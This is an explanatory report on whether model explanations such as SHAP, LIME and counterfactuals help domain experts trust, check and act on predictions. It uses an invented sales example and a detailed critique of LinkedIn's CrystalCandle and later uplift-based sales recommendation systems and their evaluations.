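# Do Model Explanations Help Domain Experts Trust, Check and Act on Predictions? Evidence from Focus Groups and Field Studies

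## Model scores, explanations and what it means for them to help

A predictive model is a computer program that takes facts about a case and returns a number, called a score, that estimates how likely something is, such as a customer buying more, a payment being fraudulent or a patient having the flu. Developers fit the model to past cases with known outcomes instead of writing its rules by hand. Companies and public bodies pass the scores to staff who decide, for example, whom to call or which payment to block. These staff are domain experts, which means they know the subject of the prediction from their work, but most of them do not know machine learning. A score alone gives them little help in deciding, as LinkedIn's sales representatives said in a focus group, so developers often add an explanation. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the work of building and testing such explanations.

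The explanations relevant to staff are mostly local, meaning that they explain the score in one case, not how the model works in general.

### From features to a score

Take an invented customer. Norwood Freight is a haulage firm that buys job advertisements from a recruitment website, and Dana is the website's sales representative for the account. The website has a model that estimates the chance, in per cent, that a customer will buy more next quarter. It has three inputs, or features, and a very simple rule:

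score = 11 + 2 × (job posts paid for last month) + 1 × (log-ins last week) − 3 × (open complaints)

Norwood paid for 18 posts, logged in 20 times and has 3 complaints open, so its score is 11 + 36 + 20 − 9 = 58. A real model may combine hundreds of features through a thousand decision trees, and then nobody can tell from the formula why a score is high or low. The usual remedy is feature attribution, which gives each feature a share of the score.

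The attribution method SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) comes from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It starts from a baseline, the score one would expect from the model without knowing anything about the customer. The website's average customer has 10 posts, 12 log-ins and 1 complaint, which makes the baseline 11 + 20 + 12 − 3 = 40. The method then feeds in Norwood's real values one at a time and records how far the expected score moves at each step. For a linear model with independent features this comes down to the feature's weight times its distance from the average:

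| Feature | Norwood | Average customer | Points per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job posts paid for last month | 18 | 10 | +2 | +16 |
| Log-ins last week | 20 | 12 | +1 | +8 |
| Open complaints | 3 | 1 | −3 | −6 |

The sum works out: 40 + 16 + 8 − 6 = 58.

When features interact, the credit each one gets depends on the order in which they are added. Suppose the model also gave 10 extra points to customers that both post heavily and log in heavily, and so few customers do either that the bonus barely moves the average. If Norwood's posts are added first, they get almost no credit for the bonus and the log-ins get all 10 points; if the log-ins are added first, the posts get the 10 points. SHAP averages over all possible orders, so each of these two features gets 5, and the new score of 68 splits into 40 + 21 + 13 − 6. The averaging rule comes from game theory, where it divides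 a team's winnings among the players. Lundberg and Lee showed that only this additive attribution meets three conditions: the baseline and contributions sum to the model's output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature never loses credit when the model changes to depend on it more. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates this result.

The theorem guarantees that the contributions add up correctly, but not that Dana will interpret them correctly. "+16 for job posts" means that Norwood posts more than the average customer and that the model's score rises with posting. It does not mean that posting causes customers to buy. Exact values also take a lot of computation, so software approximates them, often by treating features as independent. Posts and log-ins are not independent, because somebody has to log in to post a job, so this approximation uses combinations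 of values that no real customer has.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, counting the copies nearest to the original most heavily. The small model's weights are the explanation. Unlike SHAP's contributions, they need not add up to the score.

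A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the output, without giving any shares. Suppose the website puts every customer with a score of 60 or more on a call list. One counterfactual for Norwood is then: "Norwood scored 58 and missed the list because it had three open complaints; with two, and everything else the same, it would have scored 61 and made the list." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, using the example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan at £45,000. They look for the smallest change that flips the result, but they admit that the smallest may not be the most useful, and that one score usually has many counterfactuals. One more job post would also have put Norwood on the list, at exactly 60, but it would make little sense for Dana to work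 towards that, since the list is meant for selling job posts.

### Trust, verification and action

Wachter and colleagues were thinking of the loan applicant, who wants to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. Dana, by contrast, has to decide what to do with a score about somebody else. An explanation could help her in three ways.

An explanation could affect a domain expert's trust, meaning her belief that she can depend on the model. Ribeiro and colleagues make trust central to their case for explanations, arguing that people do not use a model they do not trust. They distinguish trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting the model as a whole.

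It could let her verify the score by checking it and the stated reasons against what she knows. In Ribeiro and colleagues' illustration, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against. A doctor can compare this list with her own medical knowledge. Dana might know that two of Norwood's three complaints concern an invoice that both sides settled last week, and that the system still lists them as open. With one complaint, the score would be 64. She might also know that Norwood is opening a second depot in the spring and will need forty drivers. No feature records that, and she can at least see from the list of reasons that the score does not already reflect it.

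Dana can't tell from either check whether Norwood will buy. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify that the prediction is correct, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the method. If a model flags a clause in a contract, the lawyer can read the clause. A forecast about next quarter is harder to verify because the outcome hasn't happened yet. Dana can catch a false input or a missing fact, which is useful, but much less so than checking the prediction itself.

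Finally, the explanation could help her decide what to do next, a property called actionability. If the complaints are real, the counterfactual suggests getting one resolved, but that may not change what the customer does. Wachter and colleagues say explicitly that a counterfactual describes how the model's output depends on its inputs, and that one can state it without knowing any causal relationship in the world. The complaints may cause customers to leave, or a bad product may cause both the complaints and the departures. In the second case, closing the ticket could raise the score without selling any posts.

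### Why trust is not the goal in itself

Researchers have confused trust with reliance. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) uses Lee and See's older definition of trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose by it. Researchers measure trust by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what the person does with the advice. One measure of reliance is the weight of advice. If Dana would have put Norwood's chances at 30, sees the model's 58 and settles on 44, she has moved halfway from her own estimate to the model's, so her weight of advice is 0.5.

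Scharowski and colleagues contrast two experiments that were both presented as measuring trust. Explanations raised "trust" in the one where experimenters counted how often people went with the machine, but left it unchanged in the one where they used a survey scale. These results don't conflict, because the experimenters measured different things. Reliance and reported trust can also differ within one experiment. Dzindolet and colleagues, whom Scharowski and colleagues cite, found that people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally.

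An employer should want appropriate reliance rather than more reliance, which means people follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Suppose the model makes 100 yes-or-no predictions about whether customers will buy more, and 80 are right. Three of Dana's colleagues work through the same 100. Ann always follows the model, Ben always overrules it, and Carla overrules it 20 times, on 15 of the wrong predictions and 5 of the right ones. Over-reliance is the share of wrong predictions that a person follows, and under-reliance is the share of right predictions that a person overrules.

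| User | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions overruled | Accuracy | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 20/20 = 100% | 0/80 = 0% |
| Ben | 0 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 20% | 0/20 = 0% | 80/80 = 100% |
| Carla | 75 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 90% | 5/20 = 25% | 5/80 = 6% |

Ann would presumably score highest on a trust questionnaire, but she adds nothing, so the company could let the model decide and save her time. Ben is an artificial case. Real people who ignore the model use their own judgement, and are right as often as that judgement is, rather than always doing the opposite of what the model predicts. Carla trusts the model less than Ann does, but she is more accurate than both Ann and the model because of which predictions she overrules. Someone who overruled 20 predictions at random would agree with the model as often as Carla does,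 but would on average overrule 16 right predictions and 4 wrong ones, and end with an accuracy of 68%.

So neither a trust score nor a count of agreements can replace the last three columns. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, note that total trust is adequate only for a model that is always right. They also searched fifteen surveys for a threshold at which appropriate trust is good enough, and found none. Whether Carla's 25% over-reliance is acceptable depends on how serious the consequences of a wrong decision are.

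The table doesn't show whether Carla followed the 75 right predictions because the model persuaded her or because she would have decided the same way without it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 addressed this problem by having people decide, see the advice, then decide again. Researchers can then look only at cases where the first decision differed from the advice, and measure how often people who were wrong switched to correct advice and how often people who were right rejected bad advice. The procedure is sound, but few workplaces would accept making every decision twice.

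*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports studies on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not add to the gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In the table's example, suppose an explanation leads Carla to drop four of her 20 overrides, three of which were correct. Her accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, though her trust may well have gone up. Raees and Papangelis list feature-based explanations among the interventions with no effect on appropriate reliance. Interventions that force people to think before they accept advice did better.

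There is still some case for building trust, because a good model is wasted if staff ignore it. But Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020) argue in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* that trust should come from experience with a system that works, and that designing explanations to increase trust directly may mislead people about what the system can do. They would measure usefulness instead. In their test, everyone does the same task with the model's output, a random half also get the explanation, and the researcher compares the two groups' performance. They would also compare these results with the model's performance alone. If the explanation raises staff scores from 70% to 75% and the model scores 80% alone, the explanation helped, but the company should still ask why staff, rather than the model, make the decisions.

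### Faithful and plausible explanations

The discussion so far assumes that an explanation gives the model's actual reasons. Faithfulness is the degree to which it does. Plausibility is how far the explanation agrees with what a domain expert already believes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes plausibility as how convincing people find the explanation.

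An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a language model turns Norwood's contributions into a narrative explanation, written in sentences, which says that Norwood is a good prospect because haulage firms are hiring. Dana finds this plausible, but the model that scored Norwood has no feature for industry, so this cannot be why Norwood scored 58. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. Their explanation showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. Those words are an absurd reason to classify a post either way, but the explanation apparently described the classifier correctly, and it was valuable because it exposed a model that nobody should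 have used.

Optimising explanations for plausibility is therefore dangerous. If the writing layer makes even bad reasons sound sensible, Carla loses one of the signals she uses to decide which predictions to overrule. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who reads a risk prediction about a defendant and assumes the attached reasons are the model's own. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

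Asking experts whether an explanation looks right therefore measures only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg add that an explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their accuracy would rise, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

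Researchers test faithfulness on the model itself, often by erasure, which means removing the feature that the explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. In the toy model, setting Norwood's posts to the average of 10 should lower the score by 16 points, to 42, and it does. Large models can't be checked this cleanly. Different tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that develops several of them, still treats faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will be perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify, and would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model and use.

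### Levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the distinction between testing explanations on a model, on members of the public and on the people who will use them. The first kind, functionally grounded evaluation, involves no people. The researcher scores the explanation method on a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features an explanation mentions. This is inexpensive, but the score is only as useful as the earlier evidence that the proxy matters to people.

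Human-grounded evaluation uses real people, often lay people, on a simplified task. Participants might see Norwood's features with an explanation and guess the model's score, or choose the better of two explanations. Application-grounded evaluation tests the explanation with its real users doing their real work, in this case Dana and her colleagues working on live accounts. Doshi-Velez and Kim also count a shortened or partial task as application-grounded, provided that domain experts perform it. They also want a comparison with explanations written by people, which for Dana might be a handover note from whoever had the account before her.

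Most of the evidence on reliance is not at that level. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay users or crowd workers, and in seven the researchers simulated the AI. Focus groups do include domain experts but usually give them no task to perform, so researchers can learn what the experts want from an explanation but can't measure whether they decide better with one.

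Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, proposed a longer scale called TRUST, named for the initials of its five tiers. Tier 1 requires that the model predict well and that the explanation reflect the model's logic and be useful to a particular group for a particular task. In Tier 2, independent experts review the explanations under controlled conditions, for instance blind and with negative controls mixed in. Tier 3 requires similar explanations for similar inputs, in language that different professions understand the same way. Tier 4 requires tests on dozens of varied tasks, and Tier 5 requires that someone act on what the explanation suggests and confirm a good result.

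The negative controls in Tier 2 are the most transferable idea here. In a heart-disease study that Sanchez and Yu describe, biologists reviewed gene interactions without knowing which were the top picks of a method called iterative random forests and which were middling or random. A sales team could do the same with placebo explanations, texts that look like reasons but carry no information about the prediction. If Dana rates those as highly as the real ones, her approval means little. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, even if she clearly preferred the real ones, that would show they make sense to her without establishing that they are faithful to the model.

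Sanchez and Yu graded four methods, and none earned the top grade on Tier 2 or Tier 4. Iterative random forests did best, and their Tier 5 evidence included laboratory experiments that confirmed four of five suggested interactions. Yu co-authored papers behind all four methods, so the grades are more an illustration of the scheme than an independent test of it.

The scheme also grades explanation methods, whereas an employer wants to know whether explanations help its staff. For Norwood's website, Tier 5 might mean resolving complaints quickly at a random half of the accounts and checking after a quarter which half has bought more. That would show whether the model's advice about complaints is worth following. Testing whether Dana chooses her accounts better with the explanation than without it would require the other experiment, which Davis and colleagues describe.

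## LinkedIn's sales representatives: what they asked for and what was built

LinkedIn earns part of its revenue by selling employers job advertisements, licences for searching its members' profiles, and online courses. Its account directors manage the accounts of existing customers. At the start of each financial year, a director receives a "book" of 5 to more than 60 accounts. She has to renew all of them and persuade some to spend more (upselling). The job resembles that of Dana, in the invented example, but a director also has to notice customers who are about to cut their spending or leave (churn).

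According to *Unlocking Sales Growth* (Jena, Yang and Tan, 2023), before directors had a model, they planned their work by going from one dashboard to another and adding what they knew from the field, which took time they could have spent selling. Every account needs attention before its renewal, so a score is mainly useful for deciding which accounts to take first and whether to approach each as an opportunity or a rescue.

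### A score without reasons

In 2020 LinkedIn gave its sales staff renewal predictions with no explanation. According to Cyprus Mail's *AI is explaining itself to humans and its paying off* (2022), the score predicted whether a client would upgrade, hold steady or cancel, and was about 80% accurate. The team that sold recruiting software didn't know how to adapt its strategy to the score, especially when a client's odds of leaving were about even. LinkedIn added explanations in July 2021.

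Jena and colleagues describe Account Prioritizer, a product that estimates how much more or less an account will spend in the coming renewal cycle than in the last one. When a customer adds one recruiting licence and gives up two job licences, the developers record growth for recruiting, churn for jobs and, if total spending fell, churn for the account as a whole. They train one model on total spending and others on the separate products, using two years of bookings, and retrain them every month. The features include past purchases, how much the customer uses the products, what return it gets from them, and how many people it has hired and lost. The developers scale each prediction by the logarithm of the account's current spending so that large and small customers can be ranked together. The resulting score runs from −100 to 100, where high means likely growth, strongly negative means a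 risk of churn, and zero means no change.

Many representatives plotted this score against the size of the renewal and sorted their accounts into groups, such as large accounts at high risk. That is a reasonable use of a bare number, but it doesn't help a director much in deciding what to do about any one customer. If an account scores −60, she knows that she should worry but not why. The customer's recruiters may have stopped logging in, in which case she might offer training, or the company may have stopped hiring, in which case training would probably waste everyone's time.

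Jena and colleagues report learning of this problem from a focus group with sales representatives, which they describe in two sentences. They write that the scores alone "may not be the most helpful". Representatives needed to know the reasons behind a score before they could decide how to act on it, and they wanted to double-check those reasons against their own knowledge.

The paper doesn't report the group's size, the questions asked or the method of analysis. It also gives no date for the group, so it is unclear whether the representatives' answers shaped LinkedIn's explanations or came after the company had built them. The company already expected representatives to want narratives. In *Building a Data-Powered Sales Intelligence Platform*, a set of slides for a 2019 conference, Vahia, a member of LinkedIn's data products team, imagines that a salesperson given only an upsell score would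 "likely" ask what it is, how it was calculated and what to do with it. Vahia then writes that "scores are not enough" and that models must provide narratives. The focus group may have agreed with the slides because the team understood its users well, or because somebody asked the representatives whether they would like narratives and they said yes.

The finding is still believable because it fits the recruiting team's trouble with bare scores. It is good enough to start a design from, but it can't support claims about how many representatives felt this way or how strongly.

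### From feature names to sentences

LIME and SHAP already give some reasons for a prediction, but Jena and colleagues found their output unsuitable for salespeople because the feature names were obscure and related features were scattered through the list. LinkedIn's solution was CrystalCandle, a program that turns feature attributions into narrative explanations. In *CrystalCandle*, Yang, Negoescu and Ahammad (2021) illustrate the program with a model that predicts how likely a customer is to buy more job slots, the product behind LinkedIn's job advertisements, when the contract comes up for renewal. The model has more than 100 features and gives one customer a score of 0.85, higher than the scores of 98% of accounts.

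CrystalCandle first runs an attribution method on that score. This example uses LIME, and the resulting list starts with `paid_job_s4` at 0.030, `job_view_s4` at 0.013, `hire_cntr_s3` at 0.011 and `conn_cmp_s4` at 0.009. The suffix "s4" means last month and "s3" means two months ago.

To turn this into English, the program needs information that the model doesn't contain. Data scientists supply it by hand in a file that places every raw feature in a hierarchy of four layers. The raw features are the bottom layer. The second layer, "super-features", groups raw features that belong in one sentence and gives them a readable name, so `job_view_s3` and `job_view_s4` both come under "views per job". The third layer, "ultra-features", groups super-features that contain nearly the same information, such as "views per job" and "viewers per job". The top layer is the category, such as "product performance",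 and the program can join sentences in the same category into a paragraph. The original design had only the two lower layers. Yang and colleagues added the other two after the data scientists who used the program asked for a way to remove repetition and join sentences.

Each super-feature also has a sentence template. The most common template has blanks for the super-feature's name, its earlier and later values, and the percentage change, which the program calculates. For this customer, the representative reads that the account is extremely likely to upsell, and then "Paid job posts changed from 10 to 15 (+50%) in the last month." The next sentence has the same form and shows views per job going from 200 to 300.

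Yang and colleagues considered having a neural network write the sentences. It would have needed many examples of human-written explanations, and LinkedIn had few because salespeople don't usually record how they reach decisions about customers.

With more than 100 features, the templates produce far more sentences than anyone wants to read, so the program has to choose. It gives each sentence the largest attribution found among its raw features. Yang and colleagues show the calculation for another customer:

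| Raw feature | Attribution | Super-feature | Sentence's score | Ultra-feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `job_view_s3` | 0.2 | views per job | 0.6 | job view |
| `job_view_s4` | 0.6 | views per job | 0.6 | job view |
| `job_viewer_s3` | 0.3 | viewers per job | 0.3 | job view |
| `job_viewer_s4` | 0.2 | viewers per job | 0.3 | job view |
| `job_qty` | 0.3 | job slots | 0.4 | job slots |
| `job_dprice_usd` | 0.4 | job slots | 0.4 | job slots |

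"Views per job" and "viewers per job" share an ultra-feature, so the program keeps the sentence that scored 0.6 and drops the one that scored 0.3. The representative first reads that views per job changed, then that the customer purchased 30 job slots.

Ranking sentences by their largest attribution is simple, and it rests on the idea that a sentence matters if anything in it matters. But it ignores the fact that SHAP contributions add up. A sentence with two features contributing 0.4 each would rank below a sentence with a single feature contributing 0.5, although the two features together moved the score more.

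By the end of 2020, recommendations built this way had reached more than 5,000 LinkedIn sales representatives. In Account Prioritizer, a director sees a list of accounts with their scores and hovers over a small "i" to read the sentences.

### The countries of job posts

The first representatives to receive these recommendations found some of the sentences confusing. For example, a change in "distinct countries of job posts" could refer to the countries where people viewing the advertisements lived or the countries where the customer was looking for staff. A representative preparing a call would want to know which, because a customer recruiting in four new countries is probably expanding, while attracting viewers from four new countries may just be luck.

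Yang and colleagues, together with the data scientists who had built the sales models, held several working sessions with representatives. They went through the top sentences one by one, asked the representatives whether each description meant anything to them and whether they needed more detail, and then rewrote descriptions and templates. They also established which meaning of the puzzling sentence was correct and renamed the super-feature. An alert shown in the paper now refers to the countries that job posts "seek talents from".

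These sessions are better documented than the focus group and probably a more useful example for other companies. The representatives were reviewing real output, so they could point to the wording that was unclear. They noticed at once that the feature's name was ambiguous, which the data scientists had missed, but they needed the data scientists to explain what the feature measured. The sessions could not test whether the explanations were faithful to the model, because the representatives would have accepted a clear description of the wrong feature.

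### What representatives could do with the sentences

Representatives liked having the facts in one place. One told LinkedIn that most of the accounts "were on my radar, but perhaps not for the reasons highlighted". As reasons for a score, though, the sentences have a gap, which a mock example in Jena and colleagues' paper makes easy to see. The customer is "very likely to upsell", and the explanation gives five drivers:

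- 240 new hires in the past 12 months, 15 of them in human resources
- 113 departures in the same period, including 29 directors
- a response rate to recruiters' messages that rose from 13% to 32%
- two usage figures that rose by 32% and 25%

The explanation doesn't make clear whether the 113 departures raised or lowered the score. A company that loses 113 people may need more advertising to fill the vacancies, or it may be in trouble and about to cut its budget. The heading presents all five items as drivers of the likelihood, which suggests that they all raised it, but the template has a blank for the change in a feature and none for its effect on the score. Norwood Freight's attribution in the toy model showed the direction of each effect with a plus or minus sign. CrystalCandle uses the size of the attribution to rank the sentences but omits the number.

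Cyprus Mail evidently drew on the same example, since its report repeats the 146% rise in responses. It reported that the customer "grew by 240 workers", but with 113 departures, net growth would have been 127. The reporter was not an account director and may have had only part of the list, but this kind of mistake is easy to make when a list gives changes without their effects.

Another, less obvious mismatch is that SHAP compares a feature with the average customer, while the template compares the latest month with an earlier one. Suppose Norwood paid for 24 job posts two months ago and 18 last month. The template would produce "Paid job posts changed from 24 to 18 (−25%) in the last month". This would be true, but Dana would take it as bad news and draw the wrong conclusion about Norwood's score. The posts still add 16 points to the score, and the earlier month isn't one of the toy model's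 features.

She might not even see it, because CrystalCandle lets data scientists set a threshold for each sentence. In Yang and colleagues' sample file, the sentence about views per job appears only if views rose by more than 10%. With the same threshold on job posts, the program would hide the feature that contributed most to Norwood's score. Data scientists can also give a feature a lower weight if it predicts well but they think representatives won't find it informative, and Jena and colleagues mention reweighting to favour sentences that people can act on. These adjustments make the list more readable, but they also move it away from the model's order of importance and towards what someone thinks a salesperson wants to hear, so the explanation becomes more plausible and less faithful.

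All this limits the checking that representatives asked for. A director can confirm that her customer hired 240 people, and she can discount the figure if she knows that half of them came with an acquisition. But she can't check how much the hires mattered to the score, and she can't learn much from what is missing. Dana's list showed all three features, so she could see that Norwood's new depot was missing from the model. With more than 100 features and only five sentences, a fact may be missing because the model lacks it, because it counted for little, or because the program removed it as a duplicate or for falling below a threshold.

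LinkedIn's staff made larger claims about helping representatives act than CrystalCandle's sentences support. *Explaining explainable AI* (Wright, 2022) quotes a blog post in which LinkedIn's Jilei Yang credited the system with helping sales teams reach customers who were having a poor experience with the products. Lekha Doshi, a LinkedIn vice president, told Cyprus Mail that representatives used the explanations to direct clients to training and support. That may well have happened, but an experienced director who reads that usage has collapsed will think of training herself, without the explanation suggesting it. Vahia's slides had set out four things to tell a representative: the opportunity, the signals, why the signals matter and what to do next. CrystalCandle's sentences covered the first two. In 2023 Jena and colleagues still listed "Next Best Actions", such as product demonstrations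 or a talk about budgets, as future work.

### Why a likely buyer may not be worth a visit

Better sentences would not have closed the gap between reasons and actions, because it begins with the score. Suppose that Dana has time for one more visit this week and two accounts to choose from. Harbour Foods is growing fast and has already asked for a price list. Pell Dental bought a package a year ago, and its staff have hardly used it, mostly because nobody showed them how. If Dana could know each account's true chances, they would look like this:

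| Account | Chance of buying more without a visit | Chance with a visit | Effect of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour Foods | 85% | 87% | +2 points |
| Pell Dental | 30% | 55% | +25 points |

A model trained on past sales doesn't separate the two middle columns. If representatives visited a random half of accounts like these in the past, the model will learn the average of the two columns and score Harbour at 86 and Pell at about 43. Dana sorts by score and visits Harbour. If each sale is worth £10,000, her visit adds £200 on average, while a visit to Pell would have added £2,500.

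An explanation of Harbour's score would not have stopped her from visiting. She would read that Harbour's job posts and log-ins are up, which is true, is the model's actual reason and agrees with everything she knows about the account. This supports the prediction that Harbour will buy, but it doesn't show whether Harbour needs her visit to do so. If anything, good reasons would make her more confident in the wrong visit. Churn predictions have the same problem. A bankrupt customer will top the list of accounts at risk, with an excellent explanation, even though no visit will save the contract.

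Predicting an outcome and estimating the effect of an action are different statistical problems. Estimating the effect requires comparing what would happen to the same customer with and without the action. Researchers call the difference between the two outcomes uplift.

### The successor system of 2025

LinkedIn later changed the score itself. Zhao, Jena and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Predictive Optimization and Generation for Business AI*, argue that ranking accounts by predicted sales sends representatives to accounts that would have bought without them. Their system instead estimates uplift, the outcome with outreach minus the outcome without it. The method they chose fits one model to past customers whom representatives contacted and another to customers whom they didn't. Both models predict the outcome for the same account, and the system subtracts the second prediction from the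 first. For Pell, the result would ideally be 55 − 30 = 25.

Estimates of this kind are hard to check because LinkedIn can observe a customer with outreach or without it, but not both. Zhao and colleagues compared four methods by sorting customers into tenths by predicted uplift, and picked the one whose results changed least from run to run. Stable estimates can still be wrong, because representatives didn't choose their past contacts at random. If they mostly called customers they had heard were expanding, and no feature records the expansion, the model will attribute to the calls extra purchases that were due to the expansion.

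The system combines uplift with a forecast of how much the customer will use LinkedIn's products, assigns accounts to representatives and labels each account "promote upsell", "prevent churn" or "boost engagement". The "prevent churn" label seems to repeat the old confusion, because it treats uplift as if it were a forecast of lost revenue. In the rules that Zhao and colleagues print, when money matters more than usage for an account, the label is "promote upsell" if uplift is positive and "prevent churn" otherwise. In their sample output, an account with an uplift of −1000 is labeled "prevent churn". By their own definition, a negative uplift means that outreach makes the outcome worse, so the sensible advice would be to leave that customer alone.

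After the assignment, a learning algorithm adjusts the recommendations daily based on how representatives respond. It counts a click as +1, a dismissal as −1 and no response as 0. So it learns which recommendations representatives open, which is some indication of their interest but doesn't show whether they were right to follow the recommendations.

The new system can still fill templates, but a language model can now write the explanations. The language model first sorts the raw feature names into groups, which data scientists used to do by hand. The system then attaches each feature's attribution and value, and the language model writes one point per group, starting with the most heavily weighted. It also adds interpretation, which CrystalCandle's templates did not. In the samples, a rise in one measure "suggests a high demand for qualified candidates", and 125 hires indicate that the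 company is actively hiring. Such remarks look like answers to the old question of why a signal matters, but they can't come from the attributions. The language model may have drawn on its general knowledge of recruiting, and a representative can't tell which part of the sentence came from the sales model.

One sample also contains an arithmetic error that a template would have avoided. It gives a rise in usage from 23.5% to 77.9% as "+54.4%", which is the difference in percentage points, but a few lines later gives a rise from 61.1% to 65.8% as "+7.7%", which is the relative change. The relative change for the first rise would be about 231%. Zhao and colleagues' process ends when the language model has written the text. MIT News describes a system from MIT researchers that then automatically evaluates the quality of the finished narrative, so that the reader knows whether to trust it.

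A more serious problem is that the sample explanations still give reasons why the account is likely to upsell, although the system now ranks accounts partly by uplift. The same fact can count against an account's likelihood of buying but in favor of its uplift. Suppose Pell's few log-ins take 20 points off its chance of buying without a visit, but only 5 points off its chance with one, because Dana would show the staff how to use the product. In an explanation of likelihood, the log-ins count against Pell in both cases. In an explanation of uplift, they contribute −5 − (−20) = +15 points and are the main reason to visit. SHAP makes this easy to calculate, because a feature's contribution to the difference between two models' predictions is its contribution to one minus its contribution to the other. Zhao and colleagues' template settings list separate thresholds for the contacted and uncontacted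 models, so the developers may have had something like this in mind, but the language model's samples show no sign of it.

Most of the tests concerned the recommendations and did not involve the explanations. Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn and compared the results on six months of past data. Of the accounts that the full system recommended for upselling, 60% went on to buy more, compared with 35% when they removed the limit on accounts per representative. They also simulated how the click-based learning would develop.

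They then gave the system to representatives in North America who served small and medium-sized customers. They decided against a randomised experiment, partly because they didn't want to withhold the tool from anyone and representatives without it might have found their sales quotas harder to meet. Instead, they compared accounts in North America with similar accounts elsewhere, using data from the six months before the launch and the six months after. They found a 59.96% lift in bookings divided by the renewal target (p = 0.018).

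By the paper's formula, that figure compares the two groups' changes over time, expressing the extra change as a percentage of the comparison group's change. Zhao and colleagues report only the lift, so the booking levels in this example are invented. If bookings outside North America went from 80% of target to 90%, a lift of 60% would mean that bookings in North America went from 80% to 96%, ending about 7% ahead. The comparison is also valid only if the two regions would otherwise have moved in parallel. Zhao and colleagues tested this on the months before launch, which is sensible but cannot rule out a later change in the American market. They also counted only sales opportunities that a representative had followed up, so the result partly reflects which recommendations representatives chose to pursue.

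Even if the whole lift is real, the explanations' share of it is unknown. The representatives in North America received a new ranking, new labels and new explanations together. As in LinkedIn's earlier sales experiments, no group received the recommendations without the explanations.

The only test aimed at the explanations was a survey. Zhao and colleagues report 86% satisfaction "across 142+ accounts", with good ratings for clarity and comprehensiveness. Because they count accounts rather than people, the number of representatives behind the figure is unknown. They report no comparison with another kind of explanation or with none. They also take it as a reason for trust that the top features in the explanations match the signals representatives consider most important. This match is evidence that the explanations are plausible. It would be reassuring in a system that predicts who will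 buy, which experienced salespeople know well. But a system that estimates whom a visit would sway is worth building because salespeople tend to get that wrong, so if it works, it should surprise them fairly often.

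## LinkedIn's surveys and sales experiments: what they measured

LinkedIn's staff tested CrystalCandle and the products built on it by surveying representatives, comparing click rates, running three A/B tests and following a group of frequent users. An A/B test randomly assigns cases or users to different versions of a product in live use. Every result favoured the new product, but the samples ranged from ten questionnaires to about 9,000 accounts in one experiment.

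### Ten replies

Yang and colleagues asked a small group of representatives to rate the new recommendations from 1 ("not helpful at all") to 5 ("couldn't do my job without them"). The ten who replied gave an average rating of 3.5, with a standard error of 0.4. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.6 to 4.4, or from lukewarm to enthusiastic. Yang and colleagues don't say how many people they asked, and those who liked the recommendations may have been more willing to answer.

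They also print six comments from a wider group, all presented as positive feedback, which show what people liked. One representative was glad not to have to run several reports to gather the same facts. Another was new to the company and felt pointed in the right direction. None of the six comments mentions the score or describes checking a reason and finding it wrong. People liked having a good briefing on a customer, and a page of recent facts with no model behind it might have pleased them just as much.

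### Clicks on the new alerts

Before CrystalCandle, representatives received alerts based on simple rules. One rule triggered an alert to sell a customer more job slots if views per job had risen by more than 10% in the past month, or if the number of job posts had risen by more than 20%. Yang and colleagues compared how often representatives clicked on the old and new alerts over the same three months.

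| Business | New alerts: clicks / displays | Old alerts: clicks / displays | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online courses | 41 / 694 (5.9%) | 25 / 1,031 (2.4%) | below 0.001 |
| Recruiting | 167 / 7,188 (2.3%) | 91 / 5,445 (1.7%) | 0.012 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if representatives were equally likely to click on both kinds. The calculation treats each display as independent, but one representative sees many alerts, so a few keen users could account for many of those 41 clicks.

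People often click on something because it is new, so Yang and colleagues started counting a month after the launch. But they could not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the model. The new alerts came from a predictive model, which may have picked more interesting accounts than the old rules did.

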